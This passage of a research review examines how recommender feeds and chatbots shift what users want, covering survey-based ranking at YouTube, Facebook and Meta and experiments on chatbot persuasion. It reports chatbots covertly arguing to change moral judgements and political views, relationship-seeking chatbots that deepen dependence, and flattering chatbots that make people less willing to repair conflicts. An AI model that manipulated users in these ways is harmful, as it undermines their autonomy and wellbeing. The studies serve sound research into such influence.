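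| Chance that an item hooks her | Session length | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. If better content raises $q$ to 5/6 and nothing hooks her, her benefit is 12, but she again watches six items on average, so session length can't distinguish the two cases.

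Surveys might show whether long sessions reflect value to users. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing people's satisfaction after a session with how long it lasted. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop using. The number of visitors also helps, because longer sessions among fewer people suggest that some users left because they were dissatisfied.

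When users can't state their preferences in a survey, they have to communicate them through their behavior. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working but listens longer once catchier music starts. Suppose that catchy music keeps her listening for ten songs and calm music for four. If she always accepts calm music, she has to refuse catchy music more than 60% of the time before calm music gets the platform more listening on average.

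Kleinberg and colleagues model both selves as having fixed preferences. They distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes how much a person values later consumption. Their model therefore explains regret, but the case for surveys based on it doesn't extend to shifts in what the reflective self wants.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* measured the gap between stated and revealed preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see more like it.

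Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet the algorithm greatly increased use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

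The audit also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user had rated highest out of the roughly twenty collected. It contained less anger and partisan content than the engagement-based feed. Hostility also fell, but almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of those without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. Twenty tweets is a small pool, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so a platform choosing from all available tweets might get a different result.

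### From a survey answer to a place in the feed

Almost nobody answers surveys often enough for a platform to rank a feed by their answers alone, so platforms predict the answers:

1. Ask a small random sample of users one question about an item they have just seen.
2. Weight the answers so that the sample resembles the whole user base.
3. Train a model to predict the answer from data the platform already has, such as the predicted chance of a like.
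4. Apply the model to every candidate item for every user, and add the prediction to the ranking score.
5. Run an experiment to see whether people who get the new ranking return more often.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe each step at Meta. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries to a question about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The survey could follow any video, including one the user had skipped. A simple statistical model then predicted the probability $\hat p$ of a positive answer, and the ranking used it as follows:

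$$\text{score} = \text{base} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\hat p > 0.76] - \beta\,\mathbb{1}[\hat p < 0.38]\,(0.38 - \hat p).$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition after it holds and 0 otherwise. A video with a high predicted probability gets a fixed boost of $\alpha$, and one with a low predicted probability loses points in proportion to how low that probability is. Videos in between keep their original scores.

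Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.5, and the recommender is choosing between a sensational story and a dry report.

| Item | Base score | Predicted probability | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational story | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.53 |
| Dry report | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.60 |

The survey term puts the dry report first, but such a term only corrects engagement ranking and doesn't replace it. With these weights, the boost is always 0.05 and the demotion never exceeds 0.19. If the story's base score were more than 0.24 higher than the report's, the story would stay first however much people disliked it.

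The predictions are also fairly rough. Bakhshi and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 80% of boosts and 60% of demotions would match what users would have answered. Cunningham and colleagues summarize a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. One reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation.

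Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports better figures for a survey question about how well a video matches the user's interests. When the new model predicts a good match, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the rule it replaced. The model takes the main ranking system's engagement predictions as inputs, so it partly uses the survey answers to reinterpret clicks and likes.

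### YouTube's valued watch time

YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012 because people were clicking on videos that didn't contain what they wanted. Views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time also included hours that people later wished they had spent differently, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

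YouTube sends out millions of surveys a month, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*. A model trained on the answers predicts ratings for everyone else, and YouTube keeps some answers out of the training to check the predictions. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommender's two goals, but it has apparently not published how much the survey term alone changed what people watch.

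### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In late 2017 Facebook showed people fewer viral videos, which reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, according to Facebook (2018). WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reports that this was about 5% of the total. The number of daily users still rose slightly, so a platform can evidently give up some viewing time without losing its audience, at least for a few months.

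Facebook went further in 2018 by ranking posts according to whether they would produce "meaningful social interactions". According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being. The system measured meaning largely by comments, shares and reactions, which are themselves forms of engagement. CNN reported that staff put together the first version in just over a month.

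The change had little measurable effect on users' satisfaction or well-being. In one test, it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to internal Facebook documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group who had gone without it for six months. Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts. By 2021, Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

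### "Worth your time" and "bad for the world"

Facebook tried to measure value more directly by asking users, "Is this post worth your time?" *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) announced that the company would use the answers to rank links, and later photos and videos. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) added questions about which posts people found inspirational and which topics they wanted less of, while keeping engagement as one signal among many. Meta still uses the "worth your time" answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 15-day test in 2020, adding the predicted answer to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

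Another survey conflicted with retention, meaning how reliably people return. In 2020 a Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted them. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often, according to a New York Times passage quoted by Gruber (2020). Facebook then approved a weaker version that left more of the objectionable posts in the feed and didn't reduce visits, according to The Week's *Facebook employees reportedly argue for making post-election 'calmer, less divisive' news feed*. A company seems likely to keep a survey term at full strength only if it doesn't reduce visits.

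### Training on return visits

A company can also make retention itself the reward. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, did this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Their system minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T(s_i),$$

where $T(s_i)$ is the time between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next. With the discount factor $\gamma$ set at 0.95, the gap ten sessions from now still counts for about 60% as much as the current one.

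Existing models predict eight kinds of response to each video, such as watch time, likes and comments. The learned policy decides how much weight to give each prediction for a given user at a given moment, and the system shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

Return time is a hard reward to learn from. It arrives hours or days late, it depends on weekends and news events, and heavy users come back quickly whatever they see. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each return time by a prediction of it, and train separate policies for heavy and light users. They also keep engagement in the objective, rewarding watch time and interactions, because return visits alone give the system too little to learn from.

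In a live test, users with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often after about 100 days than users whose ranking weights came from an ordinary search method. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. These retention gains are small, but the researchers say they are well above the threshold for significance on such a platform. The test compared two whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding return visits.

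### What the changes cost

In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey terms improve retention, although several platforms had told them privately that they do. Meta has since reported improvements in two published experiments. The table lists these alongside the older cases.

| Change | Effect on use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | Views fall 20% at once | YouTube |
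| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovers and rises within three months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Facebook shows fewer viral videos | Time spent falls about 5% | WGBH |
| Facebook removes some quality terms for a test group | Impressions are up about 0.4% after a month, but activity is lower after two years | Cunningham and colleagues |
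| Kuaishou rewards return visits | App opens rise 0.45% in about 100 days | Cai and colleagues |
| Meta adds predicted intention to return | Sessions per user rise 0.03% in 14 days | Bakhshi and colleagues |
| Meta adds predicted interest match on Reels | Total engagement rises 5.2% | Meta |

In two of the older cases, the apparent effect reversed over time. YouTube's demotion looked harmful after three weeks but beneficial after three months, while Facebook's removal of quality terms looked beneficial after a month but harmful after two years. Launch experiments typically last one or two weeks, so companies may reject changes that would have helped in the long run.

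Newer results suggest that optimizing for surveyed satisfaction need not reduce engagement. In the Reels test of more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose too. In the test by Bakhshi and colleagues, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, but sessions rose by only three in every 10,000, with a confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. They acknowledge that 14 days can't establish long-term value.

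What these results show also depends on the survey question. Bakhshi and colleagues found that knowing whether someone intended to return raised the accuracy of predicting next-day visits from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests did not improve accuracy significantly. If companies choose questions by how well they predict visits, the answers will resemble engagement. A man hooked on gambling videos can truthfully say that he is very likely to return. Total use also still matters to Meta. Its *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) presents a rise of more than 20% in US viewing time as a success of the company's recommendations.

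### When satisfaction rises because tastes moved

Suppose a reader with preferences (2, 1) rates dry reports at 2. One recommender learns to find unusually good dry reports, which she rates at 2.5. Another gradually changes her preferences to (0, 3) and shows her sensational stories, which she rates at 3. The second recommender gets better survey results, although she would have rated the same stories at 1 before the change. Her ratings are honest and accurate in both cases, but the survey doesn't show how she came to be satisfied.

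A survey right after each item is a form of real-time reward, so a system that maximizes total survey scores over a long horizon has the same incentive to shift people's preferences as one that maximizes clicks. Surveys remove the reward for influence that people regret, as with clickbait, but not for influence that leaves them content. Once converted, for example, Bob would give his conspiracy videos the highest rating.

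YouTube partly recognizes this. It notes that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and it demotes those videos anyway on the advice of trained evaluators. Demoting videos this way helps with false claims, which an evaluator can check, but not with changes of taste.

Retention has a similar weakness. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are good evidence that she finds it worthwhile. But if the app has become a habit, or has changed what she finds worthwhile, return visits also reflect its influence. At Kuaishou, app opens rose steadily for 80 days and then sharply until day 100. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the training worked, but growing habits could produce the same curve.

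Changed tastes probably account for little of Meta's improvement in the two-week test. Their share could be larger over several years, but no platform appears to have published an estimate. A company could make one by giving its comparison group the new recommender for one day at the end of a long experiment. Suppose the average rating is 3.9 among people who have had the new recommender for a year and 3.6 among those who have had the old one. If the second group's average is 3.8 on its day with the new recommender, then 0.2 of the 0.3-point gain comes from better choices for people whose tastes the new recommender hadn't shaped. The other 0.1 may come from shifted tastes or from more accurate predictions for long-term users. Having both groups rate the same videos would help separate these two explanations.

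### Asking earlier and later selves

One response is to take users' earlier preferences into account. Platforms have years of dated survey answers, so they could train a second model only on answers people gave in their first months, and use it to predict what each user would have said then about today's items. Averaging that prediction with the current model's would work like the 2022 penalty on distance from initial preferences, with surveys in place of a formula for choices.

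Such a model would be imprecise, because one person answers very few surveys and the predictions would rely mostly on other newcomers' answers. It would also hold people to their early preferences. Sethuraman and colleagues point out that someone may want to hear from different friends a year from now. Facebook keeps updating its predictions and repeating its surveys, which allows for changes in what people want but also accepts any shift the feed has caused. The early answers may be more useful as a warning. If satisfaction by current standards keeps rising while predicted satisfaction by the standards of the first months keeps falling, the company has a reason to investigate.

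Asking later helps with a different problem. Right after a video, a viewer may still be excited, whereas the next morning she may mainly remember that she went to bed at two. Facebook conducts most of its surveys outside the immediate reaction to a post, and Gupta says they give a more complete picture of which posts people value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they did. In the earlier example with $p = 0.75$, the user wanted two items and watched five. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimizing this gap, because people who never open the app also don't regret time spent on it.

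Delaying the survey doesn't help if the person has changed in the meantime. Like final reward, an answer given a month later depends on preferences the system may have changed. Asking for approval both before and after the change, as Pettigrew proposed for nudges, would be stricter. A survey could also ask a user directly whether the feed has changed her interests and whether she is glad of it, but she might not know, particularly if the change was slow.

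Some platforms ask people about their last session when they next open the app. The survey therefore reaches only people who came back, and misses those who regretted the session enough to delete the app.

### Who answers and who can game the answers

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and 4% of satisfied users answer but only 2% of dissatisfied ones do. The survey will then show 75% satisfaction. Bakhshi and colleagues weight responses to correct for differences in age, region, activity and time on the platform. These weights cannot correct the bias that remains if annoyed users are less likely to answer than other users who match them on all four traits.

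Satisfaction ratings are similarly misleading when dissatisfied users leave. If 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 100 of the dissatisfied ones quit, the satisfaction rate rises from 70% to 78% although nobody is happier. A company should therefore count the people who left when it compares ratings over time.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three degrees of good in between. Participants also got different answers when they asked people whether a post made them angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry.

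Random surveys are harder for outsiders to manipulate than likes or reports, because outsiders can't choose when a survey appears. But the model that predicts survey answers relies heavily on likes, comments and similar signals, so someone who fakes those may still raise a post's predicted rating. Creators can also adapt to whatever the ranking rewards, as publishers did when Facebook promoted posts that drew comments.

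The company has the most room to game the surveys, because it writes the questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. It could also search for one that justifies the feed it already has. In the Reels experiment, the new model was trained to predict survey ratings, and those ratings were also one of the measures of its success, so their rise mainly shows that the training worked. A more informative test would use a question chosen before the experiment began and never used in the ranking.

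## Measuring how conversations with a language model change what people want

A recommender chooses from a catalogue, but a chatbot can write almost anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 fragments. Users also write instead of picking items from a slate, so researchers can't use the logit formula, which infers preferences from the item someone picks and the ones they pass over. To find out whether a conversation has changed what people want, researchers have to ask them or give them options to choose from.

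Conversations also tend to change beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in a city where her partner doesn't want to live. If the chatbot focuses on her career, she may learn new things about the job and also come to care more about getting ahead. Either change could lead her to take the job. On some subjects, the change is mostly in beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker when the researchers told the AI not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Halving the length of its replies made no clear difference, and neither did warning people that it would try to persuade them.

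Conversation lets users say what they want. Diana can tell a chatbot in one sentence that she wishes she liked exercise, which the reward functions in her decision process can't express. But if she has been talking to the chatbot for a while, she may have picked up some of her words from it.

Experiments with chatbots have mainly measured changes in opinions, value priorities, and desire for the system. An opinion is a view on a particular question, such as whether to raise a tax. A value priority is the weight someone gives to one general aim, such as success, relative to others. Desire for the system is how much someone wants to keep using a chatbot or to have one as a companion. Opinions depend heavily on beliefs, so value priorities and desire for the system are closer to preferences in the strict sense.

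### What to compare a conversation with

As with feeds, a before-and-after questionnaire can't show what caused a change, because ten minutes of thinking about a problem may be enough to alter people's answers. The effect researchers measure depends on the comparison group they choose.

| Comparison group | What the difference measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | The effect of the whole experience | Whether thinking about the subject alone would have done the same |
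| A fixed text written by AI | What an exchange adds to reading | Any influence of the text itself |
| A conversation about something else | The effect of discussing this subject with the chatbot | Whether any discussion of it would have done the same |
| The same chatbot without one feature, such as flattery | The effect of that feature | Any influence the chatbot has without it |
| A human in the same role | Whether AI influences people more than a person would | Any influence that both have |

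*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. The AI advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information an AI can supply quickly.

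In the last of these experiments, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. A donation costs money, so it is better evidence of a changed mind than a survey answer is. But it doesn't distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in preferences, because donors may give more after learning what a charity does without caring any more about children.

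People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed their partner was human and others believed it was an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. A comparison between an AI and a human adviser therefore includes the effect of what people believe about their adviser, unless the researchers hide which adviser is which.

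### Value priorities after a short conversation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's value priorities when it isn't meant to. They recruited 200 American adults and gave each three dilemmas that people had posted online, including the one about the job in another city. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. The participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

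The experiment had three phases, with one dilemma in each. In the first and third, nobody used AI. In the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. They had to send at least five messages before moving on, unless the ten-minute limit ran out first. The researchers had instructed the models to act as thinking partners, without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 people read a fixed text in the same interface. The researchers had assembled this text from the output of the same three models, and it restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

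The questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, consists of short portraits of people, and respondents rate how much each one is like them on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues divided its 57 portraits into three sets of 19, so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. They first checked on 100 other people that the sets gave similar results. To measure priorities rather than a general tendency to give high ratings, they subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. The main outcome was

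$$\frac{4\,\mathrm{OC} + 3\,\mathrm{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\mathrm{CO} + 5\,\mathrm{ST}}{10}.$$

Here OC is openness to change (independence and novelty), SE is self-enhancement (achievement and power), CO is conservation (security and tradition) and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others). A positive result means that the person puts personal aims ahead of social ones. The effect of a chatbot $c$ in phase $p$ is the change in its group's average $\mu$ since the first phase, minus the change in the reading group $B$:

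$$\tau_{c,p} = (\mu_{c,p} - \mu_{c,1}) - (\mu_{B,p} - \mu_{B,1}).$$

For example, if a chatbot's users went from −0.40 to 0.10 while readers went from −0.40 to −0.33, the effect would be 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.43.

All three chatbots moved people toward personal aims, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the effect came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the readers. People's raw scores for self-transcendence, or concern for others, hardly changed, but their average rating rose, so these scores fell relative to that average.

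By the next task, the effects had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. About a third of this reduction came from a rise in the readers' scores, and the rest from a fall in the chatbot users' scores. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points for each chatbot, so a shift smaller than that may have lasted. By the third phase, the chatbot users' value profiles had also become less varied relative to the readers'. The difference was in how strongly they favoured some values over others, and the researchers found no sign that people were converging on the same ranking.

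The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from the extra time spent thinking. Extra time wouldn't readily explain why all three groups moved in the same direction, but three chatbots trained on similar data could share an emphasis. The dilemmas were about other people, and Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether the effect would be larger if participants discussed their own lives.

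When participants gave advice, they reused more words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Their ratings of the chatbot did not significantly predict how far their values had shifted, so a company that relied on user ratings would probably not have noticed the shift.

If preferences are what a person values at a given time, this was a brief induced preference shift. A person's general ranking of values usually takes years to change, and the study gives little reason to think that one conversation altered it. But people often consult a chatbot just before making a decision. The woman who asks about the job could accept it within the hour and live with the decision for years after her priorities have returned to normal.

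### Moral judgements two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a more durable effect when the chatbot was trying to persuade. In the study, 53 people rated from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that covertly tried to change their rating, and four with one that kept to subjects unrelated to morality. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

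| What the chatbot argued for | Before | Right after | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The average rating of the other acts hardly changed. The difference between the second and third ratings was not significant, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

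One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will tend to give a lower one the next, whatever happens in between. The comparison acts don't fully rule out this explanation, because their high and low ratings are averaged together, so opposite shifts would cancel. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude it, but choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem.

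It is also unclear how deep the change went. Participants also rated how severely each person should be punished, and after two weeks those ratings did not differ overall between the two chatbots. If people had really come to see the acts as more or less wrong, one might expect their views on punishment to change too.

### Opinions and eight weeks of covert argument

Most research on AI persuasion measures political opinions right after a conversation in which the AI openly argues for one side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's agreement with political statements by 2.9 points more than a written message from the same model. This made the conversation 41% more persuasive, which implies a total effect of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained one month later.

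A company or government that wanted to change its users' views might do so less openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

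Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the groups were the same size and people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The covert effect would then be indistinguishable from zero, and it would be unlikely to be even a quarter as large as the effect of the open conversation.

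The comparison favors the open conversation if the researchers measured its effect soon afterwards. But if only 40% of the effect remained after a month, as in the GPT-4o experiment, it would still be about 8 points, far more than 1. The gap probably has less to do with secrecy than with how much argument people heard. Few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, and in the conspiracy experiments an open warning did not noticeably weaken persuasion.

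Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. This is good evidence against one fear about gradual influence, but weaker evidence about preference shifts that arise from training, since the chatbot in the experiment was told to argue one point and had not learned from millions of users which replies change people most. Chatbots also have many more opportunities to influence people on subjects they discuss every day, such as their work and relationships.

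A chatbot with no instructions to persuade may not change political opinions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side moved people toward it, while the same models without such instructions had no detectable effect. The confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The thinking partners in the value study did have an effect without trying to persuade anyone. Perhaps it is easier to change what someone focuses on while considering a dilemma than to change their position on a familiar political question.

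Studies have reached different results on whether a chatbot can strengthen people's existing views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but that instructing the AI to strengthen those views did not increase their confidence. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment in which people spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward Harris, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points toward Trump. People who talked to a chatbot on their own side also came to favour their candidate more. The two studies could both be right, because the first measured how confident people were in their views and the second measured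 how much they favoured a candidate.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

A company has an obvious reason to cultivate people's desire for its AI system. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how this desire develops. Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person can come to want something more while liking it less.

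The researchers varied how much a chatbot behaved like someone seeking a relationship, for example by joking, talking about its supposed feelings and showing interest in the user. They added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B. They multiplied the vector by a number from −1, which made the chatbot cold and formal, to +1, which made it intensely personal. Users find steering harder to override than a written instruction.

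In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters or UK policy, and gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people talked to a chatbot once and answered questions again a month later.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the relationship-avoiding versions more. Over the four weeks, however, people became sadder each week that their conversations were over, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, people who had used those versions rated themselves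 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their initial answers. A single conversation had no significant effect a month later.

This is some of the best evidence so far of an AI system changing a preference, because the question about companionship concerned AI in general and people answered it both before and after the conversations. But the study compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so part of the 5.8-point difference could come from cold chatbots putting people off. Discussing personal matters rather than policy raised the same intention by 7.5 points, slightly more than the chatbot's warmth did. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

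To supplement their questionnaires, Kirk and colleagues gave people the option of saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. 44% did so. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two experiments. Within the month-long experiment, people said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, but the warm versions as a whole did not differ significantly from the cold ones.

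The researchers classified 23% of people as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. But by the same classification, wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, 28% of people would show both by chance, which is more than the study found. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the people with relationship-seeking chatbots also discussed personal matters, there was one more for every 11.

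Most of these effects peaked at a multiplier of 0.5 and were weaker at 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot excessive. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 language models. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at a multiplier of 0.28, and that models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year. Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

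### Flattery and the choice of whom to ask

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their life with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Compared with the other group, those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, on seven-point scales. They also rated the chatbot's replies as better and were more willing to use it again.

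The experiment measured these effects immediately, and each concerned one particular conflict. Someone who is less willing to apologize may value the friendship as much as before but believe the other person was at fault. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the non-flattering chatbot may have caused part of the difference by making people more critical of themselves.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The gap between people's willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the flattering chatbot than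 with the neutral one. People with the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

The result about advice may reflect a difference between the chatbots rather than a change in preferences, because the weekly question asked people about the chatbot they had been using. People may prefer the flattering one just as readers click more on a better feed, with no change in taste. The gap appeared early and then stayed about the same, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would give both groups the same chatbot at the end, just as showing identical slates to two groups of recommender users can reveal whether they differ. The drop in social satisfaction is harder to explain this way because it concerns people's lives outside the experiment.

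In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering chatbot. They mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### How long the changes lasted

| Experiment | What changed | Effect at first or during use | Last measurement |
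|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale | Near zero at the next task |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements of particular acts | 0.5 points toward leniency on a nine-point scale | Still present after two weeks |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | About 10 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% left after one month |
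| Velez and colleagues, covert argument | Opinion on one policy | 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks | No later measurement reported |
| Kirk and colleagues | Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points out of 100 after four weeks | None after the conversations ended |
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to repair a conflict | 0.49 points lower on a seven-point scale | Immediately afterwards |
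| Ibrahim and colleagues | Preference for the chatbot over friends as an adviser | 0.37 points on a seven-point scale | During three weeks of use |

Shifts in opinions and moral judgements appear to last longer than shifts in value priorities, but the follow-up tests differed. In the moral study, people rated the same acts again and may have remembered the arguments or their own previous answers. In the value study, they faced a new dilemma. A conversation may change someone's verdict on one question for weeks without changing what they care about on another. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people on both old and new questions after the same delay.

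The value questionnaire and the question about AI companionship come closest to measuring preferences themselves. People's questionnaire answers shifted, but the shift had mostly gone within one task. The change in desire for AI companionship took weeks of conversation to appear. Kirk and colleagues measured that desire on the day people lost access to the chatbot, when they may already have been missing it, so it isn't known whether the desire faded once the conversations stopped.

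## Training a language model not to shift preferences

A developer could adapt the 2022 recommender penalty to chatbots by replacing the parts that depend on a catalogue. A simulated user (a language model playing a person) would replace the user model, a questionnaire would replace choices from a slate, and a trusted assistant would provide the baseline. Researchers have studied several parts of this design, but nobody appears to have published a training run that penalizes a language model for changing what its users want. The closest run penalizes false beliefs.

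### One round of training

1. Build a simulated user from a real person's survey answers, including their circumstances, what they say they value and a problem they want to discuss.
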